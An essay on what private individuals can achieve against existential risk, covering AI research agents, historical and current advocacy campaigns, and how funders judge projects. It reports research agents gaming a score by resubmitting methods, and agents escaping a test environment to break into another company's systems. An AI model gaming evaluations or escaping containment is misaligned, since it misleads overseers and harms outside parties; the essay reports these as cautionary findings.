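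Suppose, for illustration, that each grant has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to something like Apollo. A fund that makes 820 such grants can expect about eight such successes and will almost certainly have at least one, but each applicant still has a 99 per cent chance of not being among them. The fund can reasonably accept those odds, and EA Funds expects most of its successor's grants to return little or nothing while a few make up for the rest. An applicant giving up a salary needs to know what happens in the other 99 cases, and there is little evidence about that.

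### What AI agents can do for one person

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks by itself, writing and running programs as it goes. If agents can do research, someone working alone might have the equivalent of a team. Two studies from the summer of 2026 got quite different results, mainly because they gave the agents different kinds of research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 of model credit, rented processors and full web access. An author of each original paper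 then graded the agents' work.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their credit. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

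Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But they also published the reviews, and a second attempt at one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Stronger models might do better, and the team plans to test some.

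The agents did much better when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten known faults of language models, such as flattering the user, stating falsehoods under pressure and giving in to requests designed to get around their safeguards. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open-weight model. Each method was allowed about 30 minutes of training on one processor and was then scored on three to five tests. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the retrained model's general abilities.

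The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a test the agents had not been trying to pass. Methods chosen for a further trial worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

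The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours. A fairer comparison would let the researchers revise their methods too.

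The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method for another chance at a higher score. Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts, but an outsider using similar agents would have to catch the cheating herself.

### The outsider and the laboratory

Parts of this are well within an outsider's reach. The code is public, the models are small, and each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors. Five agents for 48 hours therefore cost

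5 × 48 × $4 = $960.

At $150 an hour, one of the human researchers could cost $1,200 for a day's work on an idea. A lone researcher who used to spend most of her time getting programs to work could now spend it on her research question.

She can also get criticism more easily. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, such as hand-picked data and overstated conclusions. Two of the three outside review tools were free, and the third cost $60. For someone without a supervisor, this criticism may be more useful than the engineering. But the automated reviewers listed serious faults among trivial ones, and the most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts that the other reviewers had reviewed unfavourably. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

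A well-equipped laboratory can do all of this on a larger scale. In one extension of the study, 12 agents worked for a week on a single larger model. At the same hourly rate, that would cost about $8,000 before paying for the processors, or a fifth of a $40,000 grant. Laboratories can also experiment on models that outsiders can't use. Chen and colleagues, two of whom were working with Anthropic, gave an agent an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on a measure of alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Even Kirgis and colleagues, a team from several universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

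Agents therefore probably help both, but they help the laboratory more with faults that already have a good test. An outsider whose contribution is one more method for reducing flattery now competes with machines that try 150 of them, and her guidance may add little. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from, they did no better than agents that chose their own direction. (Both groups had read the same research literature, so this does not show that human ideas are useless.)

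Her prospects are better where no test exists. Somebody has to notice a new kind of failure, decide what would count as evidence of it and build the first measurement before agents can search for remedies. The agents' poor judgement in the open-ended study suggests that people still have an advantage in this work. But an inexperienced person working alone is also most likely to go wrong here. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-check questions could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither the agents nor the humans notice. A laboratory can ask several specialists to look for such errors, while an outsider who lets agents write most of her paper may have only herself and more agents to check it. She would do well to spend part of her grant on a few hours of an expert's time.

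## What can a private citizen achieve through public argument and political pressure?

Even sound research needs someone with authority to act on it. Citizens who turn to politics try to make that happen in four main ways.

Private citizens can inform officials. This works when an official would act differently if he knew more, and works best when he already has a decision to make, as with the legislators who became more likely to support a bill after a technical briefing. Citizens can also move public opinion, so that officials who know about a risk worry that ignoring it will lose them votes. However, many people favour policies that never affect how they vote, so officials may not worry even when a poll shows a large majority. Citizens can organise others, which turns agreement into letters, meetings, donations and votes, and can keep up the pressure after news coverage fades. Finally,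 they can make an issue safe for insiders to raise. An official or engineer who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet to avoid looking like a crank, but he risks less by speaking once outsiders have made the subject familiar and a few respectable people have spoken.

### Szilard's letters and his council

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Six years later he had no permanent job and was doing experiments at Columbia University as a guest. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he drafted a letter to warn President Roosevelt. Albert Einstein signed it, and Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it in October 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that month.

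Few private letters have had such a direct effect, but the committee began with only $6,000 for materials, and many historians give more credit for the full bomb project to a 1941 British report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. If the letter did make a difference, it increased existential risk by helping to start the project that produced the first nuclear weapons.

Szilard spent much of his later life trying to limit the danger from nuclear weapons. In July 1945, about 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project signed his petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering it public terms of surrender. The petition went through army channels, and Truman probably never saw it. Szilard worked inside the project by then, but he no longer had an intermediary who could reach the president directly, as Alexander Sachs had reached Roosevelt.

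After the war, Szilard and other atomic scientists lobbied against leaving atomic energy largely under military control, and in 1946 Congress put it under a civilian commission. University of Notre Dame (2025) lists this campaign among its evidence that progress on nuclear arms has usually come from protest and organised advocacy. The campaign is better evidence of what the scientists achieved as a group than of what Szilard achieved, since he was one of many. In 1960 he persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, of the value of a direct line between Moscow and Washington. The line opened in 1963, but other people had also proposed one, and the Cuban missile crisis had shown both governments how slowly their messages travelled.

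In 1962 Leo Szilard founded what became the Council for a Livable World, which raises money for Senate candidates who favour arms control. A small state has as many senators as a large one and its campaigns cost less, so modest donations go further there. In its first year the council backed George McGovern in South Dakota, who won by 597 votes. With a margin that small, the council's money may well have decided the result, but so may many other things. The Senate approved the test ban treaty the next year by 80 to 19, so McGovern's vote was not needed. Szilard was already a famous professor at Chicago when he founded the council, but it still supports candidates decades after his death in 1964.

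### Forsberg and the nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg had trained at a peace research institute in Stockholm and then founded her own small institute in Massachusetts. In December 1979, she spoke to a conference of anti-nuclear groups, several of which already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop as well. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," which appeared in April 1980, proposed that both countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. She and another activist also drew up a four-year plan to win over the peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics.

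The campaign grew quickly. Nearly a million people attended a rally in New York on 12 June 1982, and that autumn voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. Support averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983.

The best evidence of influence comes from inside the White House. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, recalled organising officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department to speak against the freeze around the country. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes an April 1982 memo in which McFarlane's predecessor wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". That same month, Reagan began to say publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. According to History News Network, Richard Burt, a State Department official, said the government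 took its "zero option", a proposal to abolish medium-range missiles in Europe, from the banners of protesters there.

But Reagan never negotiated a freeze. The Senate rejected a freeze resolution, and the Democrats adopted the idea in 1984 but lost 49 states to Reagan. Some of his biographers argue that he had hated nuclear weapons all along. George Bush instead argued that the military build-up ruined the Soviet Union and that the freeze would have prolonged the Cold War, as ZNetwork's *It was the summer* reports. Wittner replies that Mikhail Gorbachev, who made the later treaties possible, took many of his ideas from Western peace campaigners and met them often. At a Wilson Center event, a former government historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly accepted Wittner's argument but disputed parts of it. The movement clearly changed what the White House said and where it spent its effort.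 Its influence on the treaties is harder to establish, since they also needed a Soviet leader who wanted them.

Forsberg deserves only part of the credit for what the freeze movement achieved. President Johnson had suggested a freeze in the 1960s, and a senator had proposed one on deployment in 1979. The senator inspired Randy Kehler, who began organising the first local referendum in January 1980, three months before Forsberg published her proposal. It passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Some kind of freeze campaign would therefore probably have existed without her. She contributed a plan and a version of the freeze that ordinary people could support, and she relied on the staff and members of established peace groups to spread both.

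### Meselson and biological weapons

In the 1960s the United States had weapons that spread anthrax, tularemia and other diseases. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the weapons programme while consulting for the government's arms control agency. He came to think it was foolish even militarily, because America already had nuclear weapons and gained little from showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale.

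The Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard Matthew Meselson in a closed session on 30 April 1969. The U.S. Senate's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), the record of that hearing, lists no other witness. Meselson also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. In a June 1969 note, now in the Meselson Archive, Kissinger thanked him for a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a deadly microbe. Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely that November.

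Nixon had other reasons to do so. The review before the decision drew on the military chiefs, the State Department, the Pentagon's analysts and the president's science advisers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points to criticism of America for using herbicides in Vietnam. It also suggests that Nixon wanted to dissuade hostile poor countries from acquiring germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb" by persuading them that the weapons were not worth having. This last reason closely resembles Meselson's own argument, so it does not rule out his influence. Either he persuaded the government of it, or officials reached the same conclusion without him.

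The case for Meselson's influence is stronger for a later decision about toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. Nixon's announcement had not mentioned them, and the army could have kept them by classing them as chemicals. Nixon gave them up too in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits Meselson alone for this. That is probably too generous, but a single adviser can plausibly settle a narrow technical question that few others are thinking about.

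Vogel's dissertation on scientists and biological weapons research treats such critics as outsiders to the system of military secrecy, but they were hardly outsiders in other respects. Meselson had a Harvard chair, a consultancy and a friend in the White House, and a citizen without these advantages might have made the same argument to no effect. Of the three, only Szilard in 1939 had almost no institutional position, and he had to rely on Einstein's name.

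### Marchers and letter writers

Most people who campaign about AI today have no such connections, so they depend on attracting many supporters. PauseAI, which a Dutch entrepreneur founded in 2023, wants a temporary halt to the development of the most powerful systems. It helped to organise a march in London in February 2026 that drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition*. A protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. In San Francisco, about 350 people marched in July, according to rf-news' *San Francisco*. About 150 came to another protest there in November, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), though its organisers had announced rallies in some 20 cities. These crowds were tiny compared with the freeze rally, and none of these reports connects a march with a change in policy.

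ControlAI, a nonprofit with at most 15 staff, directly lobbies lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its employees are not outsiders in the sense used here, but the volunteers who write to lawmakers through its website are. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that more than 30,000 people have sent over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers.

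The main evaluation is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped to found, a conflict of interest they declare. By May 2026, after 16 months, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed ControlAI's statement. About half of the members who had not signed before a briefing signed afterwards. The evaluation compares ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed.

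That ranking depends on whom one counts. Only 93 of the 125 sit at Westminster, and about half of those are in the House of Lords. Counting members of the House of Commons alone gives a different picture:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
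| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI still did well for a campaign with about three people working on British lawmakers, most of whom had never considered the subject. The People's Pledge, by contrast, started with 61 per cent of the public on its side. The Big Ask only needed MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little, but 200,000 people wrote letters in support and the campaign led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI has so far obtained two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered as of May. Its statement is also milder than its aim, since signatories call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI and some might oppose a ban.

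An hour of letter writing may achieve about as much as an hour of professional briefing. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which ControlAI estimates won over 5 to 10 lawmakers, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email takes two minutes, volunteers spent between 33 and 67 hours per signature. Three staff working for 16 months spent roughly 7,700 hours, or about 60 hours for each of the 125 signatures. The comparison is rough, because the estimate for the emails is ControlAI's own guess and the staff made the volunteers' work possible. A volunteer also gains little by sending her MP the same letter again, while an adviser can go on to the next MP.

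### What insiders can do

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI which automates AI research could advance too fast for anyone to control, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work. By 2 August, according to Willison (2026), there were 1,324 signatories, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

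People who work in the AI industry and call for limits on it have several advantages over other citizens. They can report what they see at work. They are harder to dismiss than protesters, whom a company can call ignorant, because the industry they want to limit pays them. They would also have to carry out any slowdown themselves. And their employers already have the government's attention. In the 15 months to the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

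OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter on the day it appeared, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). But a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that he felt this breach "viscerally", and on the day the letter appeared he suggested pacing AI development. The breach therefore probably explains much of the change in mood.

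Outsiders also had a part in the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two nonprofits that helped organise it. It is impossible to tell from the letter alone whether years of public campaigning had also made the subject safer for employees to raise. John Schulman, one of the signers, hoped the letter would make it safer for others to raise, by making it common knowledge that the industry may need to coordinate.

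Insiders attract more signers by asking for less, as AI lab employees did in their open letter. Peter Wildeford, who now works on AI policy, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. The letter names no mechanism, deadline or level of danger. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, thinks this was skilful, because people who disagree about the size of the risk could all sign. One signer from Google even thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. An outsider doesn't need colleagues' agreement and can ask for a treaty or a ban.

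### Are advocates scarce?

Some campaigners argue that AI policy has plenty of good ideas but too few people pressing for them. Somebody has to turn a proposal into legal language, find a legislator to introduce it and keep asking until it passes. By one advocate's estimate, American AI governance has three researchers for every person doing this work, partly because most grantmakers come from research. If that is right, another advocate could get several neglected proposals taken up, which would help more than another paper that goes unused.

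ControlAI's amendment shows how advocates can turn a general wish to slow down into a proposal that officials could carry out. A supportive MP drafted it with the group's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and it defines what counts as an emergency. But only 11 MPs co-sponsored it, so even a finished text needs far more support than a small group can easily gather.

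Pressure can also provoke a response from opponents with more money. The freeze led the White House to organise against it, and AI regulation now has opponents too. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes rules it regards as stifling innovation, and Public First Action, which wants companies to disclose more about advanced AI. Political groups concerned with AI have raised more than $200 million for the 2026 American elections. A few hundred marchers can't have caused all of this spending, since the companies had plenty of other reasons to lobby. The spending may still force new advocates to work harder for each vote than the first ones did.

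A related worry is that one party will adopt the cause and the other will then oppose it. The freeze began with support from both parties but ended up in the platform of the party that lost in 1984. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group that recruited MPs from a single party, fell from over 130 members to 49 after that party lost the 2024 election. ControlAI has some protection because its signatories come from several parties.

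One person's actions can damage other campaigners' credibility. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which whoever is most eager to take a risky step takes it on everyone's behalf. In November 2025, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats that it attributed to someone linked to Stop AI, a group known for blocking doors. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Stop AI denounced the man and had warned the authorities. PauseAI says that Stop AI's founders left PauseAI because it would not let them break the law, but newspaper readers may not know one group from the other. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020), a study of Black-led protests in 1960s America, found that peaceful protests moved nearby voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones probably moved white voters towards the Republicans in 1968.

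### Organising or going viral

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, thinks many newcomers get frustrated with protests, which take a lot of cooperation and start small, and would rather make a post or video that changes many minds in a few days. She thinks the expected value of this approach is quite low and prefers a strategy that takes perhaps three to six years and produces benefits along the way.

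Experiments on lobbying support part of her view. For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) had constituents phone a random selection of Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. A few organised people can therefore affect a vote without a mass audience, at least on a bill already before the legislature that few voters feel strongly about. A ban on superintelligence would meet much stronger resistance.

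*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared American towns where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the conservative Tea Party movement's first national rallies, with towns where it stayed dry. Dry weather led to larger crowds, stronger local groups, more Republican votes in 2010 and more conservative voting by the area's representatives in Congress. One well-attended day of protest can therefore matter a great deal, but part of the effect seems to have come from people who met at the rallies and kept working together. Unlike PauseAI, the Tea Party also had hundreds of thousands of protesters and a major party that wanted their votes.

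The freeze had both kinds of success. Its local referendums and church meetings began two years before the New York rally, and *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012), a post on the social movements blog Politics Outdoors, notes that small groups had been protesting since the first atomic bombs. But the movement also gained from a sudden hit, Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth*, which came out in the spring of 1982 and described a nuclear war in graphic detail. Schell's readers could sign a petition and join a local group because organizers had spent two years setting these up. The campaign shrank when press coverage declined after 1983, and in 1987 it merged with an older group to form Peace Action, which continued to lobby against nuclear weapons.

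## Can enabling others substitute for one's own competence?

The nuclear freeze campaign needed people who understood the weapons and people who could draw a crowd to a local meeting. Randall Forsberg knew enough to write the proposal. Most of the volunteers who collected signatures for it could not have written it, but they only had to choose a good petition or trust somebody who had.

Object-level competence is the ability to do direct work, such as running an experiment or drafting a treaty, and the ability to tell good direct work from bad. Recruiters, donors and organisers can clearly manage without the first ability, but it is much less clear that they can do without the second. Most of the disagreement about enabling work is about whether they need the second.

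### The case for leaving the work to others

A research programme needs someone to find rooms, pay stipends, answer applicants and chase mentors who have stopped replying. Someone can do this work without a view on how to align an AI system, and researchers who do it themselves have less time for research.

Sometimes the worse organiser should do the organising. Suppose Ann's research is worth 10 units a year and Ben's is worth 1. A training programme would be worth 15 units a year if Ann ran it and 10 if Ben did. If Ann runs the programme and Ben does research, they produce 16 units between them. If they swap, they produce 20. Ann is better at both jobs, but Ben has what economists call a comparative advantage in organising, because he gives up only 1 unit of research to do it and Ann would give up 10.

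Some people have achieved a good deal this way. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off university to study AI safety, found that research didn't interest her, and worked as a web developer before founding The Curve, a conference that brings together people who disagree about AI. She thinks her best preparation was helping a small, disorganised team rescue an earlier conference that had to change venue at the last minute. Aric Floyd, who hosts a popular video series on AI for 80,000 Hours, used to be a film and television actor. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker tells both stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She thinks capacity building suits people who are enterprising, sociable, good at operations or good at explaining the subject. Only explaining the subject requires much knowledge of it, and she thinks this skill matters more for writing and videos than for programmes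 and events.

Donors have also done well without doing research themselves. Coefficient's first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, according to its chief executive, whom Hazell (2026) quotes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. The first round had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

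But none of these people was ignorant of the work. Weinberg had studied it for months. Floyd left a workshop persuaded that AI was dangerous but doubtful that theoretical research was the remedy, which is a judgment about the work itself. Coefficient employs specialists. The examples show that an enabler can leave the research to others, but not how much she needs to know about it.

### What a buyer cannot recognise

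The essay *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* gives the clearest argument that someone who enables others needs to know quite a lot herself. Somebody may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years. Jeff Bezos has the billion, but he cannot tell that person from the thousands of others who claim to know, many of whom sincerely believe it. An American president has the same difficulty with advice on economic growth. More money doesn't help, because it attracts more people who claim to know.

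This applies to recruiters as well as donors. Someone who runs a reading group decides what goes on the reading list, which speakers to invite and which jobs to recommend. If she has no view of her own, she passes on the view of whoever wrote the syllabus.

How much knowledge does judging take? To see whether a proposed test would catch an AI system that hides its aims, a funder has to think of other ways in which the system could pass it. That is a large part of designing the test. Judging is still somewhat easier than doing. A judge can start from what the experts on both sides accept and concentrate on where they differ, and she doesn't have to come up with the idea. So the knowledge required is less than a researcher's but well above a newcomer's. The Coefficient grantmaker seems to agree, since she expects capacity building to do a lot of good when "thoughtful, high-context individuals"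 run it. ("High-context" is the field's word for people who know it well.)

### Picking one project in ten

A simple model shows how much judgement is worth. Suppose an enabler must pick one of 10 projects, whose true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She sees only how good each project looks to her, and her impressions have a correlation of r with the truth. They are worthless at r = 0 and perfect at r = 1.

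The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so that is how good her favourite looks. But part of what she sees is error. A project that looks x standard deviations better than average is really, on average, only r × x better. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore

1.54 × r standard deviations.

| Correlation of her judgement with true quality | Expected quality of her pick if the average project does neither good nor harm | Expected quality if the average project does harm of 0.5 |
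|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 0.73 |

If the average project is neutral, a poor judge does a little good and a good judge does four times as much. In the last column, where the average project is harmful by half a standard deviation, she breaks even at about r = 0.32 (1.54 × r = 0.5). Below that, she does net harm even if she chooses as carefully as she can. Nobody knows whether the average project is harmful, but the assumption isn't absurd, since sensible people in the field have proposed opposite policies.

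An enabler could also fund nothing. If she had r = 0.2, and knew both that her judgement was this weak and that the average project did harm, she would fund her favourite only if it looked at least 2.5 standard deviations better than average. That would happen in about one in 16 batches of ten projects, so she would do almost no harm and almost no good. Enabling is dangerous when someone with r = 0.2 believes her r is 0.8.

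Having more applicants can make up for weak judgement, but only slowly. With neutral projects, a judge with r = 0.2 needs about 50 applicants to do as well as a judge with r = 0.8 and only two applicants.

The model assumes that project quality follows a bell curve, but many funders believe that a few projects are worth more than all the others together. If they are right, spotting those few matters more than the table suggests. The model also assumes that the nine rejected projects don't happen. If another funder would have paid for the best one anyway, the gain is smaller. It also holds r fixed, but applicants learn what a donor likes and write their proposals to match, which makes good and bad proposals harder to tell apart. Nobody appears to have measured r for people who fund or recruit for work on existential risk, so the figures are useful mainly for seeing how the results depend on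 the inputs.

### How a novice can judge between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. His novice has no opinion on the subject that she trusts enough to use. He separates esoteric statements, which she has no means of checking, from exoteric ones, which she can check. She then has five possible sources of evidence:

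1. The arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Ratings by people who judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Goldman thought these five sources of evidence gave novices some grounds for trust, and called his conclusion a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that people use all five, but argues that using them well in a lasting dispute takes the expertise the novice lacks. Work on existential risk is a hard test for both views because it has few clear results and they arrive slowly.

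Goldman thinks a novice can compare two experts' arguments without following the technical parts. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, and he never rebuts hers, the most likely explanation is that she knows more. Goldman admits that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Levy thinks a prepared debater will always outshine a real expert, unless the expert also debates well. In AI safety, many arguments concern systems that nobody has built, so experiments can't show that a fluent speaker is wrong. Written proposals are probably worse evidence than they used to be, because a language model can draft a smooth answer to any objection. A novice can still check claims that don't require expertise, such as whether a paper that the applicant cites contains the figure she gives.

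Goldman shows that agreement among experts can add no evidence beyond the first expert's opinion. Suppose an adviser endorses 80 per cent of good projects and 40 per cent of bad ones. His endorsement is twice as likely if the project is good, so a donor who began at even odds should move to 2 to 1. If a second adviser with the same record judges independently and also endorses the project, the odds double again to 4 to 1. If he repeats whatever the first says, the odds stay at 2 to 1, however many more people repeat it. His agreement also adds nothing if he endorses 40 per cent of the projects the first has endorsed, whether they are good or bad.

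People who work on AI risk have often taken the same courses, read the same forum and been paid by the same funder, so five endorsements may reflect only one or two independent opinions. Levy adds that scientists are right to rely heavily on each other, and that telling healthy reliance from herding requires knowledge of the particular field. A donor can at least ask each adviser whether they had heard the others' opinions before forming their own.

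Credentials are scarce in a young field, and the existing ones don't certify that someone's work will reduce risk. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can train a model, but poor evidence that her project will make anyone safer. A place at MATS is more relevant, but it only reflects the judgement of those who chose her. Levy objects that the novice must now decide which judges of experts to trust, which is the original problem again. A later paper, also called *Experts*, makes the related point that knowing who the experts in a field are is itself a narrow kind of expertise, which somebody has to acquire.

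Interests are the easiest of the five to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A donor can quickly find out that a researcher owns shares in an AI company. But researchers who live on safety grants also have an interest, since their income depends on people continuing to believe the danger is serious, and the two pressures are hard to compare. Goldman worried most about biases that a whole discipline shares, because then every expert a novice consults has the same bias.

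He thinks track records are probably the best source of evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer whose predictions are repeatedly right must know something, even if nobody else understands how she makes them.

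The most important claims about existential risk may never become exoteric, or checkable by non-experts. If no catastrophe happens, the work may have succeeded or the danger may always have been small. A donor can check smaller claims, such as a researcher's prediction about what AI systems would be able to do by 2026 or whether an experiment would work. Levy's example of a car mechanic shows the limit of such checks. If the new brake pads work, the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Similarly, a record of finished projects is good evidence that an applicant will finish the next one, as Sempere's look at past grants suggested, but poor evidence that anybody needs it.

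So a novice can learn a fair amount about the applicant but much less about the project. This fits Kim's idea of dividing up grantmaking, with different specialists evaluating people and projects. A donor who once managed engineers could judge whether an applicant is honest and likely to deliver, and let someone else judge whether the work matters.

Levy may be too pessimistic about this kind of choice. His main examples are public disputes such as climate change, where one side has spent heavily to look credible. Among ten applicants for a small grant, several may be plainly unprepared, and Levy accepts that people can filter out some bad sources with ordinary caution. Goldman's tests could improve a newcomer's judgement somewhat, but they seem unlikely to bring it anywhere near 0.8.

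### What grantmakers need to know

Professional grantmakers have to make these choices every week, and by their own account they don't need to be leading researchers. Hazell spent two and a half years on AI governance and policy grants at Coefficient, his first full-time job in AI safety after graduate school. He thinks the work suits people who notice gaps, judge character well, communicate clearly, take initiative and prefer breadth to depth, and that it probably doesn't suit anyone who would like to spend six months on a single research question. Grantmakers come from all kinds of backgrounds, and their remit is so broad that they often have to defer to other people.

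General skill is most useful in what funders call passive grantmaking, the evaluation of proposals that arrive. Much of this work is reading budgets, tying the second half of a grant to milestones, or telling applicants they need to hire someone. In one online discussion of the shortage of grantmakers, a participant suggested recruiting experienced people from other kinds of philanthropy, who would lack only the context. Another proposed that these recruits handle budgets and performance targets while part-time advisers assess the technical side.

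Domain knowledge matters much more in active grantmaking, where the funder decides what the field lacks and then finds someone to do it. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants at Coefficient, spends most of his time drawing out better proposals, for instance by pitching research agendas to promising researchers. That seems very hard to do without understanding the agendas. Hazell mentions information security as a field where a specialist could find projects that other grantmakers would miss. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient has moved towards strategy work and headhunting because it had received no good applications for filling some important gaps, even though this work takes far more staff time per dollar than its other grantmaking. The share of grantmaking jobs for which general skill is enough may therefore be shrinking.

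Hazell says that a week or so of shallow investigation can turn up exciting opportunities in an area his team had noted but never examined. However, the person who spent that week already knew the surrounding field and had colleagues who could criticise the result. Hazell also warns that a grant may seem "obviously" good only to someone who has spent months on the subject. The executives who approve grants haven't, so a grantmaker has to know the case well enough to argue it to them.

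Funders' own backgrounds may distort what they support. An advocate who had run an AI policy group in Washington blamed this for the field's shortage of advocates. In 2025 he reviewed the public biographies of staff at five AI safety funders. Counting partial experience as a fraction, he found the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 experts in political advocacy. The ratio was fairly close to his estimate for the whole field, and he concluded that researchers were funding people like themselves. However, he counted policy analysts at think tanks as researchers, and the largest of the funders had recently turned down his group. The figures would also fit if funders had first decided that research mattered more and then hired people who could judge it.

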